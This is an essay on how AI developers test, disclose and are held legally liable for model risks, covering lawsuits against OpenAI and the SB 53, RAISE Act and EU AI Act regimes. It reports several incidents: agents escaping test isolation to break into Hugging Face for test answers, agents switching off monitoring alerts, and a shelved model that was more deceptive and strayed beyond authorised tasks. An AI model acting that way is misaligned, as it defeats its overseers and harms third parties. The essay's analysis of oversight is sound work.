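xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, also without a card. Researchers at rival companies criticised it, and many readers assumed that xAI had done no safety testing. But Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. xAI published a card on 20 August, six weeks after the release. When it released Grok 4.1 that November, it published the card at the same time.

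If the companies' accounts are right, test results existed for both models, but the public could not see them. A few weeks' delay is a mild fault if the results are reassuring, but customers were already using the models and couldn't know whether the results were reassuring.

### The week of testing for GPT-4o

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their 16-year-old son, Adam, to kill himself. They also allege that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, brought forward the May 2024 launch of GPT-4o to compete with Google, which "made proper safety testing impossible", as the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported. Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, told TIME that OpenAI tested the model for a week instead of months. OpenAI denies the claim and says it tested the model thoroughly.

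Some evidence supports the claim that OpenAI hurried. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), from a later suit, repeats the one-week claim and quotes an employee who said, "We basically failed at the process." The employee, who spoke anonymously to the Washington Post in 2024, also said that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the newspaper that the company "didn't cut corners", but she acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff.

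Both sides could be partly right, because the length of testing matters less than what the tests could detect. A computer can put thousands of questions to a model in an afternoon, but a study of how vulnerable people use it could take months. The Raines' more telling allegation is that OpenAI tested GPT-4o with one harmful question at a time, and that the model got perfect scores in several categories, according to the Daily Citizen's *AI Company Rushed Safety Testing, Contributed to Teen’s Death, Parents Allege*, an article on an advocacy group's website. OpenAI tested its successor, GPT-5, on longer conversations.

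A model might give a dangerous reply to one isolated question in 1,000, but to one in 20 asked late in a long conversation. A tester who asks it 300 isolated questions has a 74% chance of seeing no dangerous replies. The same 300 questions asked late in long conversations would probably produce about 15. Long conversations mattered especially for GPT-4o. According to TIME, OpenAI's guidelines had once required the model to refuse to discuss self-harm, but before the launch OpenAI changed them so that the model should not "change or quit the conversation".

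The Raines allege that OpenAI tested GPT-4o inadequately because it was hurrying to beat Google, not because it feared what the tests would show. If they are right, OpenAI could be negligent or reckless, but it would not be like firm B.

The Raines' *First Amended Complaint* also alleges that OpenAI's systems "tracked but never stopped" Adam's decline. If so, the company had evidence of harm after the launch, regardless of what its tests had missed. It is less clear whether OpenAI *knew* about the harm, since the evidence may have been in a database that no employee had read. Diamantis argues that a company's software can be part of its mind, and might therefore say that OpenAI knew.

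### GPT-5.3-Codex and a test that OpenAI lacked

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its own safety framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that the framework required extra safeguards at that level against dangers such as the model hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI didn't seem to have added them. California law requires large developers to follow their published frameworks.

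OpenAI denied breaking the law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Fortune). It said the framework was ambiguously worded and required the safeguards only for a model that was also capable of "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex "did not demonstrate" this ability. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said the framework did not look ambiguous to him.

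The argument about wording is a legal question, but the argument about evidence is similar to the one about solvents. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and its experts' judgement. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. If that is right, OpenAI had good reason to think that the new model might have long-range autonomy, and the model's failure to demonstrate it on substitute tests was only weak evidence that it lacked the ability.

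OpenAI was open about the weakness of its tests, so this does not look like concealment. But it resolved the uncertainty in its own favour. When a company cannot tell whether a model has an ability, it can add the safeguards until it knows more or leave them out until somebody proves the model needs them. Leaving them out gives the company less reason to develop a better test. California's attorney general would not tell Nolan whether his office was investigating.

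### Florida's claim that OpenAI knew

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that they marketed ChatGPT as safe and reliable "despite knowing the danger". It blames ChatGPT for suicides, for helping mass shooters and for addicting children.

Some of these claims are stronger than others. The state objects that OpenAI's advertisements do not mention that ChatGPT can be wrong. That omission could make the advertisements half-truths, but OpenAI has hardly concealed the problem, since the chat window warns users that ChatGPT can make mistakes. To show that ChatGPT is unreliable, the state cites public research, including a study in which chatbots made errors in about 45% of answers about the news. To show that OpenAI hid a danger, the state would need evidence that the company knew something the public did not.

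In a separate, private suit, a woman alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the shooter planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That may be a good answer about one man's plans, but it would be a poor excuse for not knowing how often ChatGPT encourages violent users, because OpenAI can investigate that with tests and its own records.

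Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the states coordinated, shared lawyers and filed complaints with long identical passages, so the suits are not eight independent pieces of evidence. OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it.

### The Hugging Face break-in

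California's suit is about the testing itself. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and of an unreleased model that was "even more capable", according to City & State PA (2026). OpenAI had tried to isolate the models from the internet, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents, or copies of the models working independently, took part over two and a half days. Hugging Face said the agents seemed to be looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test and had accessed five customers' datasets.

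OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July, and on 26 August it published a report acknowledging that its models had also compromised parts of its own research systems. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the company had misled the public by promising secure test environments and robust monitoring.

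Bonta also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had told the public about only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

The two figures might measure different things. OpenAI may have given investigators a count that included brief escapes that harmed nobody, and published only the serious ones. Details of each incident would settle this, but Bonta says that OpenAI refused to give his office a full account and mostly sent public material and redacted messages. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that every major AI company faces the same problem, that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, and that it would continue to share information with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered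 changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

What OpenAI knew during the attack is also in dispute. OpenAI says it found out only days later, when Hugging Face told it. Bonta alleges in his complaint that in the preceding weeks OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. Ignoring the signs would have been reckless, whereas missing them would have been careless at most.

OpenAI was at least running the kind of test that critics want developers to run. In the lawsuit, Bonta objects to the poor isolation and monitoring, not to measuring a model's hacking ability, so developers would be wrong to conclude that such measurement is legally dangerous and that they should do less of it. Still, the suit raises the expected cost of testing, and a company that was already reluctant to test could use it as an excuse.

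### Bad news that companies acted on or published

At least one AI company has also disclosed unfavourable test results about its own model. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release the next month. According to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026), OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

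Delaying a flagship model is expensive for a company with rivals close behind, so the delay is better evidence of good faith than a promise would be. Firm A should have done the same after its positive cancer test. But outsiders learned only the verdict and a rough description of the problem, not the full results, so they could not check whether OpenAI applied the same standard to the models it released.

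Other companies have published awkward findings too. The Future of Life Institute notes that xAI's model card for Grok 4.1 reported increases in deception and manipulation. Meta wrote that it could not rule out that Muse Spark, without safeguards, would substantially help someone carry out a chemical or biological attack.

In October OpenAI reported that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. Boone notes that Bonta cited the report in his lawsuit a month later. He was entitled to do so, but the episode illustrates Wagner's argument that firms that volunteer bad news give their opponents evidence.

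These disclosures make it unreasonable to assume, without other evidence, that a missing result must have been bad. They don't prove that the companies disclosed everything, because a company can publish ten embarrassing findings and withhold a much worse one.

### Abilities kept inside the company

The public can experiment with a model that is on sale, but it knows much less about models that developers use only themselves. Retraction Watch (2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* that on 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, containing solutions to or progress on 372 problems. Mowshowitz reported that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it made progress on roughly 9% of them.

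Mathematicians learned a great deal from those manuscripts about the model's mathematical ability, but almost nothing about its other abilities. A model that can prove hard theorems may or may not be good at hacking banks, and only people with access to it can find out. OpenAI also chose when to reveal what the model could do. If it had kept the manuscripts private, outsiders might not have known that the model existed.

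Regulators can be nearly as badly informed as the public. After the Hugging Face break-in, 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI. In *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the Pennsylvania Attorney General said the company had "released" an experimental model in July, although OpenAI had been testing it internally. The states learned about the more capable model because it had attacked another company.

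There is little public evidence about what AI developers tell their boards. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. If directors were not told about a public product, they might well not hear about an internal one. Even an informed board may lack the power to act. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Meta's safety framework gives its board no say over deployment, and that OpenAI's leaders can overrule the company's safety advisers.

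#### When secrecy is an advantage

A firm that hides a product's danger usually gains by keeping customers who would stop buying if they knew. An AI developer could also gain by hiding an ability that gives it power over other people. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, including some in virtually every major operating system and web browser. It also wrote working programs to exploit them, for as little as $50 a run. Anthropic disclosed this, but a developer that kept such an ability secret could break into rivals' or governments' computers, and the owners would have little reason to hurry to protect themselves.

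A company with an impressive model usually wants customers and investors to know about it, which discourages this kind of secrecy. But some abilities are worth more when kept secret, such as predicting share prices or being unusually good at persuading voters. A model that predicts share prices would make its owner less money once other traders learned to expect it.

Disclosure can also bring restrictions. In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a successor to Mythos with added safeguards, and within days the US Commerce Department ordered it suspended on national security grounds. A developer that expects the same treatment might keep its next model in-house and say little about it.

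Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into computers would help criminals do the same. But a developer can say that a model has an ability without explaining how to use it. It can also warn the people at risk, as a firm that finds a flaw in a browser can tell the browser's maker first.

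## Legal duties to test and report on AI models

AI developers have largely decided for themselves what to test and what to publish. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act now limit that freedom. The two state laws mainly require developers to describe their safety work, while the AI Act also requires them to test their models. A duty to disclose may not be enough by itself, because firms that must publish whatever they find can, like the solvent makers, have less reason to look.

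### Which models the laws cover

GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces the California law, and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* contains the amended text of New York's. The two laws share many sentences. Both apply to "frontier" models, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and most of the duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

Both laws deal with catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model evading control, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a weapon such as a biological one. A chatbot that encourages individual users to harm themselves is outside both definitions.

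The threshold of 10²⁶ operations may already be out of date, because Anthropic says some of its leading 2026 models took less computing than that. If Anthropic is right, neither state requires a safety report on those models. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to change the definition.

The strictest duties in the AI Act apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly the most capable models on the European market. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

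| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and its Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Developers publish a plan for assessing risks and must follow it | Same, but the plan must be "in detail" | Developers must evaluate models and try to make them misbehave |
| Internal use | The plan must cover it, and the state gets confidential summaries of any assessments | Same | Unclear under the Act; the Code covers risks during development |
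| False or misleading statements | Illegal if about catastrophic risk, unless reasonable and in good faith | Same | Fines for misleading the Commission when it requests information |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general, plus a new state office | European Commission |
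| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |

### Testing little in California or New York

Neither state requires developers to run any particular test. A large developer must publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it assesses whether a model has dangerous capabilities. When it releases a new frontier model, it must summarise the assessments it made under the framework, their results and how far outsiders were involved. A framework that described no assessments would probably be illegal, but one that committed the developer only to a multiple-choice exam on virology might be legal.

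A developer that does little testing therefore faces little legal risk, as long as it didn't promise more. If a company promises a controlled trial of whether its model helps novices make a pathogen, then skips the trial to meet a deadline, it has broken the law, but a rival that never promised a trial has not, even if its model is more dangerous. This gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, and OpenAI has already relied on ambiguous wording to defend its release of GPT-5.3-Codex. A company can also weaken its framework, but it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, so critics can see what it removed.

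The fines are small for companies of this size. Suppose the trial would cost $3 million, and the company thinks there is a 50% chance that California will catch it and impose the maximum fine of $1 million. The expected fine is $500,000, far less than the cost of the trial. The company might well worry more about bad publicity.

The ban on misleading statements is more useful against a company that avoids testing. The exemption covers only statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. If a chief executive says, and honestly believes, that a model can't help anyone build a bioweapon, a court could still find the statement unreasonable if nobody at the company checked.

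#### Internal use and incidents

Both laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a developer need not publish a safety report on a model it uses only internally. The developer must still explain in its framework how it manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also send the state a summary of "any assessment" of those risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. The developer can choose that other schedule in California, but needs the state's agreement in New York.

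A developer that has made no assessment has nothing to summarise, so the words "any assessment" have the same weakness as the American chemical-reporting rule that applied to DuPont. The public will not see the summaries, because both states exempt them from their public-records laws.

Developers must also report "critical safety incidents". California gives them 15 days from discovering one, while New York gives them 72 hours from when they learn enough to reasonably believe that one has happened, even if they have not officially decided that it has. New York's wording is better suited to a company like GM, whose staff kept the ignition switch problem from the only committee that could declare it a defect.

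But few events have to be reported. A developer whose model escapes from a test environment without injuring anyone seems to have to report it only if the escape caused catastrophic damage, or if the model deceived the developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

### Amendments and federal law

Legislators in both states dropped provisions that would have made it harder for developers to remain ignorant. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, added the good-faith exemption, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and made assessments of internal use confidential.

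New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Earlier drafts included outside audits and whistleblower protection, but the final law has neither (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026).

Federal law could override both statutes. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* notes that President Trump issued an executive order aimed at limiting state AI regulation shortly before New York's governor first signed the act. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but an act of Congress can displace one, and Pozza, Scott and White (2026) describe the RAISE Act as being in tension with the administration's push for a single federal law. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply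 where federal law preempts it. If Congress displaced the state laws without creating its own duties, American developers would lose one reason to test, though a weak one.

### The European duty to test

Article 55 of the AI Act requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to "perform model evaluation" using methods that reflect the state of the art, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do something harmful. A developer that cancelled its evaluations out of fear of the results would break this rule, even if it never said anything misleading and its model turned out to be harmless.

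The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out the details. The Code is voluntary, and a developer can show compliance with the Act in other ways. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

Several parts of the Code deal with the reasons why a negative test result can be weak evidence:

- Developers must use elicitation methods at least as good as the state of the art and match what a likely attacker could do, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). A harness that throws away a model's reasoning would be hard to defend under this rule.
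- Testing must include an open-ended search for unexpected behaviour, as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets out. This gives developers some chance of finding an ability that nobody thought to look for.
- The report to the Commission's AI Office must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Officials can therefore check whether a low score reflects a weak model or a bad test.
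- Developers must update the report if better evaluation methods materially undermine their case that the risks are acceptable. For their most capable models, they must normally update it every six months anyway.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), outside experts must also assess the model unless it is comparably safe to one already shown to be safe, or the developer cannot find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts.

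A standard that depends on the "state of the art" has the same weakness here as in the asbestos cases. A few AI companies employ many of the people who could improve AI testing. If none of them invests in better tests for manipulation, for example, each can truthfully say that it used the best tests available.

The AI Office also needs enough experts to notice a poor test. When the Code came out in July 2025, the experts who had chaired its drafting urged the Commission to expand the office's safety unit to 100 people. Developers send the office nearly unredacted reports but have to publish only summaries, and only where necessary, so the public has to trust the office's judgement.

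#### Models that never reach the market

The European rules are less clear about internal use. The AI Act generally does not cover a model that a company is still researching or developing, according to the IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. However, the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model can count as on the market if its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Purely internal uses are exempt, unless the model has systemic risk.

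A company that used its best model throughout its Paris office might therefore have to comply even before it sold the model to anyone. If it used the model only in San Francisco, it could argue that the model had never reached the European market. Developers that sign the Code also agree to assess risks during development, but signing is voluntary.

#### What a developer that tests little risks in Europe

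RiskTemplate (2026), a compliance website, gives the maximum fine as 3% of global turnover or €15 million. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, 3% is €600 million. A 1% chance of that fine has an expected cost of €6 million, which is more than the cost of the trial in the California example. Article 101 of the Act also allows fines for intentionally or negligently giving the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a request.

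The duties applied to new models from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not demand information, seek access to models or order recalls until 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission has therefore had only four months to show how strictly it will enforce the duties. It may be lenient with a developer that tries to comply but falls short. The Code already lets a developer deliver its full report up to 15 working days late if it promptly sends an interim report and the AI Office thinks it is acting in good faith.

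### Do lawsuits encourage ignorance?

In the United States, a developer that does little testing faces more legal risk from lawsuits by injured people than from SB 53. But *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) argues that the prospect of lawsuits can also discourage testing. A record of careful testing can help a company show that it took reasonable care. As with toxic products, though, it can also give plaintiffs evidence of causation and expose the company to punitive damages.

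Ramakrishnan thinks this is especially worrying for AI because society depends heavily on developers to discover the risks. Makers of cars and chemicals face similar lawsuits, but regulators can also order them to test or report. American AI developers have no comparable regulator.

The suits against OpenAI show that the threat of being sued can also give a company a reason to test. In its answer to the Raine family's complaint, which Ramakrishnan quotes, OpenAI said that GPT-4o had passed "thorough testing". A company that expects to be sued wants to be able to say this, but it gains most from tests that its model will pass, such as the single-question tests that the Raines complain about.

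#### Weil's case for strict liability

Gabriel Weil, another law professor, wants developers of the most advanced models to face strict liability, however careful they had been. According to Ramakrishnan, Weil thinks negligence law cannot deal with behaviour that nobody could have predicted or prevented. A court applying negligence law asks which precaution the developer should have taken. If none would have worked, Weil argues, the court cannot find the developer negligent and the victim gets no compensation.

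Weil also argues that negligence claims can fail on causation. A plaintiff who shows that the developer should have tested more must also show that more testing would probably have prevented the injury. If the best available test had a 40% chance of revealing the dangerous behaviour, the plaintiff cannot show this, even though skipping the test was careless. Developers are therefore less likely to be held liable for skipping tests when the available tests are poor.

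#### Ramakrishnan's reply

Ramakrishnan answers that releasing an unpredictable model can itself be negligent. A developer that cannot rule out serious harm still chooses whether to release the model, and a jury can decide that it should have waited. Courts already apply this reasoning to other products. In 2014 Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use.

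Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer defended itself by saying that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. The developers all claimed instead that they had taken reasonable precautions. A company that told a jury it had released a dangerous model that it could not control would risk punitive damages.

Judges have often relaxed the rules on causation when those rules would otherwise defeat a whole class of deserving plaintiffs. In the American case *Zuchowicz*, the court held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident happens, a jury may infer that the act caused it. Under that approach, the plaintiff in the example might win despite the 40% figure.

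Ramakrishnan is probably right that negligence law can apply to an unpredictable model, but proving negligence could still be hard. The jury has to decide whether the risk was unreasonably large when the developer released the model. If the developer hardly tested it, the plaintiff may have to rely on the fact that AI models in general are unpredictable, which is equally true of models most people would consider safe enough to release.

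Ramakrishnan proposes a partial solution. If a model clearly malfunctions, for example by encouraging a user to commit suicide, the plaintiff could take the case to the jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved that it had taken reasonable care. Ignorance would then put the developer at a disadvantage, because it would struggle to prove this without good test records.

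#### Why strict liability might not help

In Polinsky and Shavell's model, strict liability removes the advantage of hiding bad results, but Ramakrishnan doubts that it would work as well in practice. Victims would still have to prove that the AI model caused their injuries, so evidence of causation could help establish the company's liability. Punitive damages would also depend on what the company knew.

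A company might even prefer to release its model in a way that hides the cause of the harm. The developer's logs may show that criminals used a model on its own servers, but if it publishes the weights, victims of a cyberattack may never learn which model the criminals used. Under negligence, the developer has to weigh this advantage against the chance that a jury will think publishing the weights was careless. Under strict liability, that chance doesn't matter, because the developer is liable whether or not it was careless.

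Strict liability also works less well when a disaster would cost more than the developer is worth. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer worth less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, while the other is more profitable but carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the company, so it may as well choose the more profitable release. Under negligence, a company that chose the safer release might persuade a jury that it was careful, and so avoid bankruptcy.

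Weil's proposal still has an advantage for victims, because negligence leaves people uncompensated if they are injured by a model whose benefits justified the risk of releasing it. Ramakrishnan accepts this because useful models benefit many people who never pay the developer, and strict liability could discourage their release. But the two would agree that a developer should not profit from failing to test. Ramakrishnan concludes that no liability rule can ensure this and that the law should require developers to investigate risks before harm occurs, with independent experts or officials checking their work. Article 55 already imposes similar requirements in Europe.

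### Making ignorance more expensive

A remedy for strategic ignorance should make cancelling a test that might have worrying results worse for a developer than running it. A legal duty to test does this most directly, provided that the fines are large enough and someone can judge the quality of the test.

Record-keeping can help with the second condition. Under the Code, developers must be able to show the AI Office the key decisions in their risk assessments, presumably including any decision not to run an important test. They must also keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations for at least ten years after a model's release. California and New York require much less. Developers there must keep unredacted versions of their published documents for five years, but they don't have to record why they rejected a test.

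Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, propose letting courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its peers. If four companies had records of testing whether their models could help with bioweapons and a fifth had none, the fifth would need to explain why. Ramakrishnan suggests a related rule under which a developer could owe extra damages after a catastrophe if it had skipped a precaution that a comparable company used and that might have prevented the harm.

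Records can also make people more secretive. If managers know that a plaintiff's lawyer may read the minutes, they may discuss awkward tests by phone, as some GM employees avoided taking notes at safety meetings. A duty to record specific things, such as each test the company considered and why it rejected any of them, would be harder to evade than a general duty to keep documents.

#### Results before and after safeguards

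The Code requires developers to compare the risks a model poses with its safeguards in place to the risks it poses when its abilities are fully elicited. Bowen and colleagues wanted developers to publish such a comparison, but under the Code only the AI Office is sure to see it. The comparison prevents a developer from relying on the model's refusals to produce a reassuring score. Suppose a model answers 2% of dangerous questions with its safeguards on and 90% without them. Officials would know that public safety depended almost entirely on the safeguards and could ask how easily someone could remove them.

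#### Whistleblowers

SB 53 protects certain employees who tell their managers or the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously, and must share the reports with directors at least once a quarter. This will make it harder for directors who receive the reports to claim later that they were not told.

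An employee can expose a company like firm A by revealing the hidden result, but an employee of a company like firm B can reveal only that managers cancelled a test. SB 53's special protections cover only staff responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who thinks the company should have tested more may not have grounds for a protected report, unless the framework promised the missing test or the engineer has other evidence of serious danger.

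Europe's Code is weaker on whistleblower protection. It mentions not retaliating against whistleblowers only as one example of a healthy risk culture. The experts who chaired its drafting said the EU still needed better legal protection for them and a dedicated way to report concerns to the AI Office.

#### Outside researchers

Outsiders can run tests that a developer would rather avoid, if they have access to the model and don't have to fear a lawsuit. Under the Code, developers must give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Developers may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, such as not misusing confidential user data, and normally cannot delay them from publishing their findings by more than 30 working days.

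This access makes ignorance less useful to a developer, because outsiders may run a test that the developer skipped and publish the result. But the developer selects the evaluators under criteria that it writes and publishes, and it does not have to give access to a model that counts as similarly safe to an older one. The access also comes after release, so it cannot prevent harm from a model that the company is still using only internally. SB 53 and the RAISE Act give outside researchers no comparable right.

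#### Evaluators inside the company

Some developers have begun to let outsiders work alongside their staff. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. It cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

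The next month, OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

An evaluator inside the company might notice a cancelled test that no outsider would hear about. The evaluator can ask why the company cancelled it and publish the company's answer if it is unconvincing, which makes deliberate ignorance riskier. But this works only if the test falls within the agreed scope and the redactions leave enough for readers to understand the problem. METR's earlier assessment of Anthropic was heavily redacted, which suggests that the second condition may not always be met.

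The comparison with bank examiners also overstates how independent AI evaluators are. Bank examiners work for the government, and a bank cannot turn them away. AI evaluators depend on the companies' cooperation, which Ramakrishnan thinks gives them a strong reason not to upset the companies. Many evaluators also used to work at the leading AI companies, and some may still own shares in them. They may still be scrupulously honest, but a law guaranteeing their access would make it easier for them to publish bad news.

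## Whether declining to test an AI model can be concealment

An evaluator at an AI company may learn that managers cancelled a test because they feared the result. The managers avoided knowledge, but it is less clear that they concealed anything, since they had no result to hide. Declining to test is not concealment by itself, but it can lead to concealment if the developer then speaks as though it had tested properly, or says nothing when it has a duty to speak.

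### The argument for calling it concealment

Suppose a developer's security team thinks there is a 70% chance that its new model can take over a hospital's computer network. A two-week, $500,000 test would probably show whether it can. Managers cancel the test because a positive result would force them to add safeguards and postpone the launch. Instead, the company gives the model a short written quiz on computer security and announces that its "safety evaluations found no evidence" that the model can attack hospitals.

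The argument that this is concealment runs as follows:

1. The developer thinks its model probably has a dangerous ability.
2. It could test for the ability properly at a reasonable cost.
3. It declines because it does not want to have the result.
4. It speaks in a way that leads others to assume it ran a proper test.
5. Customers, investors or regulators would want to know that it did not, and that it suspects the model has the ability.
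6. Therefore, the developer is hiding something material.

The developer is hiding the state of the evidence and its own suspicion, both of which it knows, rather than the ability itself, which it has not confirmed and the model may lack. A man selling a used car does the same if he suspects the engine is cracked, refuses a mechanic's offer to look, and advertises the car as having "no known faults".

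This distinction matters if the model later turns out to be very bad at hacking. The developer could no longer be fairly accused of hiding a dangerous ability, but it could still be accused of hiding the state of the evidence, because hospitals that relied on the announcement took a risk they did not know about. The hospitals might not be owed any money, though, since nobody attacked them.

The third premise is unnecessary. If the managers had cancelled the test only to save $500,000, the same announcement would have misled readers just as much. Their motive determines whether the developer's ignorance was strategic and affects how much blame the developer deserves, but whether it concealed anything depends on what it said and what it knew at the time.

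### What courts have decided

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether a developer can conceal something by declining to test a model, although parts of the argument rest on settled law.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015) supports the fourth premise. It held that an opinion can mislead by implying an inquiry that never took place. The Court also said that every statement of opinion asserts that the speaker holds the opinion. "We believe the model cannot attack hospitals" is therefore false if the company's leaders think it probably can. The Court added that an opinion can contain a claim of fact, as when a chief executive says she believes her televisions are the sharpest *because* they use a patented technology. Similarly, "we believe the model is safe because it passed all our hacking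 tests" is false if the company cancelled the main test and the model failed another.

The ruling concerns securities filings, which AI developers have begun to make. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites one that Anthropic amended in November, in which the company warned that an AI catastrophe might be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover. As the law firm Pillsbury explains, investors who sue over such a filing must identify particular facts about the inquiry that the company "did or did not conduct". Investors who have never heard of the cancelled test cannot identify such facts about it.

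Fraud law covers statements made elsewhere. The U.S. Supreme Court observed in *United States ex rel. Schutte v. Supervalu Inc* (2023) that fraud generally depends on whether the speaker honestly believed the statement. According to a Varsity Tutors bar exam guide, under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* a speaker also has the guilty knowledge that fraud requires if she knows that the basis for her statement is insufficient. That describes a developer that reports finding no evidence when it knows its quiz was unlikely to reveal any. A plaintiff would still have to show that they relied on the statement and lost something as a result.

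The current lawsuits against AI companies may not settle the question. Florida's suit against OpenAI includes a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation, according to PPC Land (2026), and the state's Attorney General accuses the company of disregarding repeated warnings. California's suit is about how securely OpenAI tested its models. The suits over GPT-4o's allegedly rushed testing are more relevant. In its answer to the Raine family, which Ramakrishnan quotes, OpenAI claims "state-of-the-art testing regarding user mental health", and a court might have to decide whether that description was fair. But these plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of rushing its tests, not of fearing what they would show.

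### Objections to the argument

The developer can conceal that it cancelled the test and that its security team was worried, even though it does not know whether its model can attack hospitals. Critics who say that such a company "hid what its model can do" are overstating their case, because nobody can conceal what they do not know.

The second premise seems too broad, because every developer leaves countless affordable tests undone. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that current tests cannot rule out any given harmful ability. It mentions a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions when users asked in Morse code, a flaw that researchers discovered only after the system's release. It would be absurd to accuse the developer of concealing that it had never tried Morse code.

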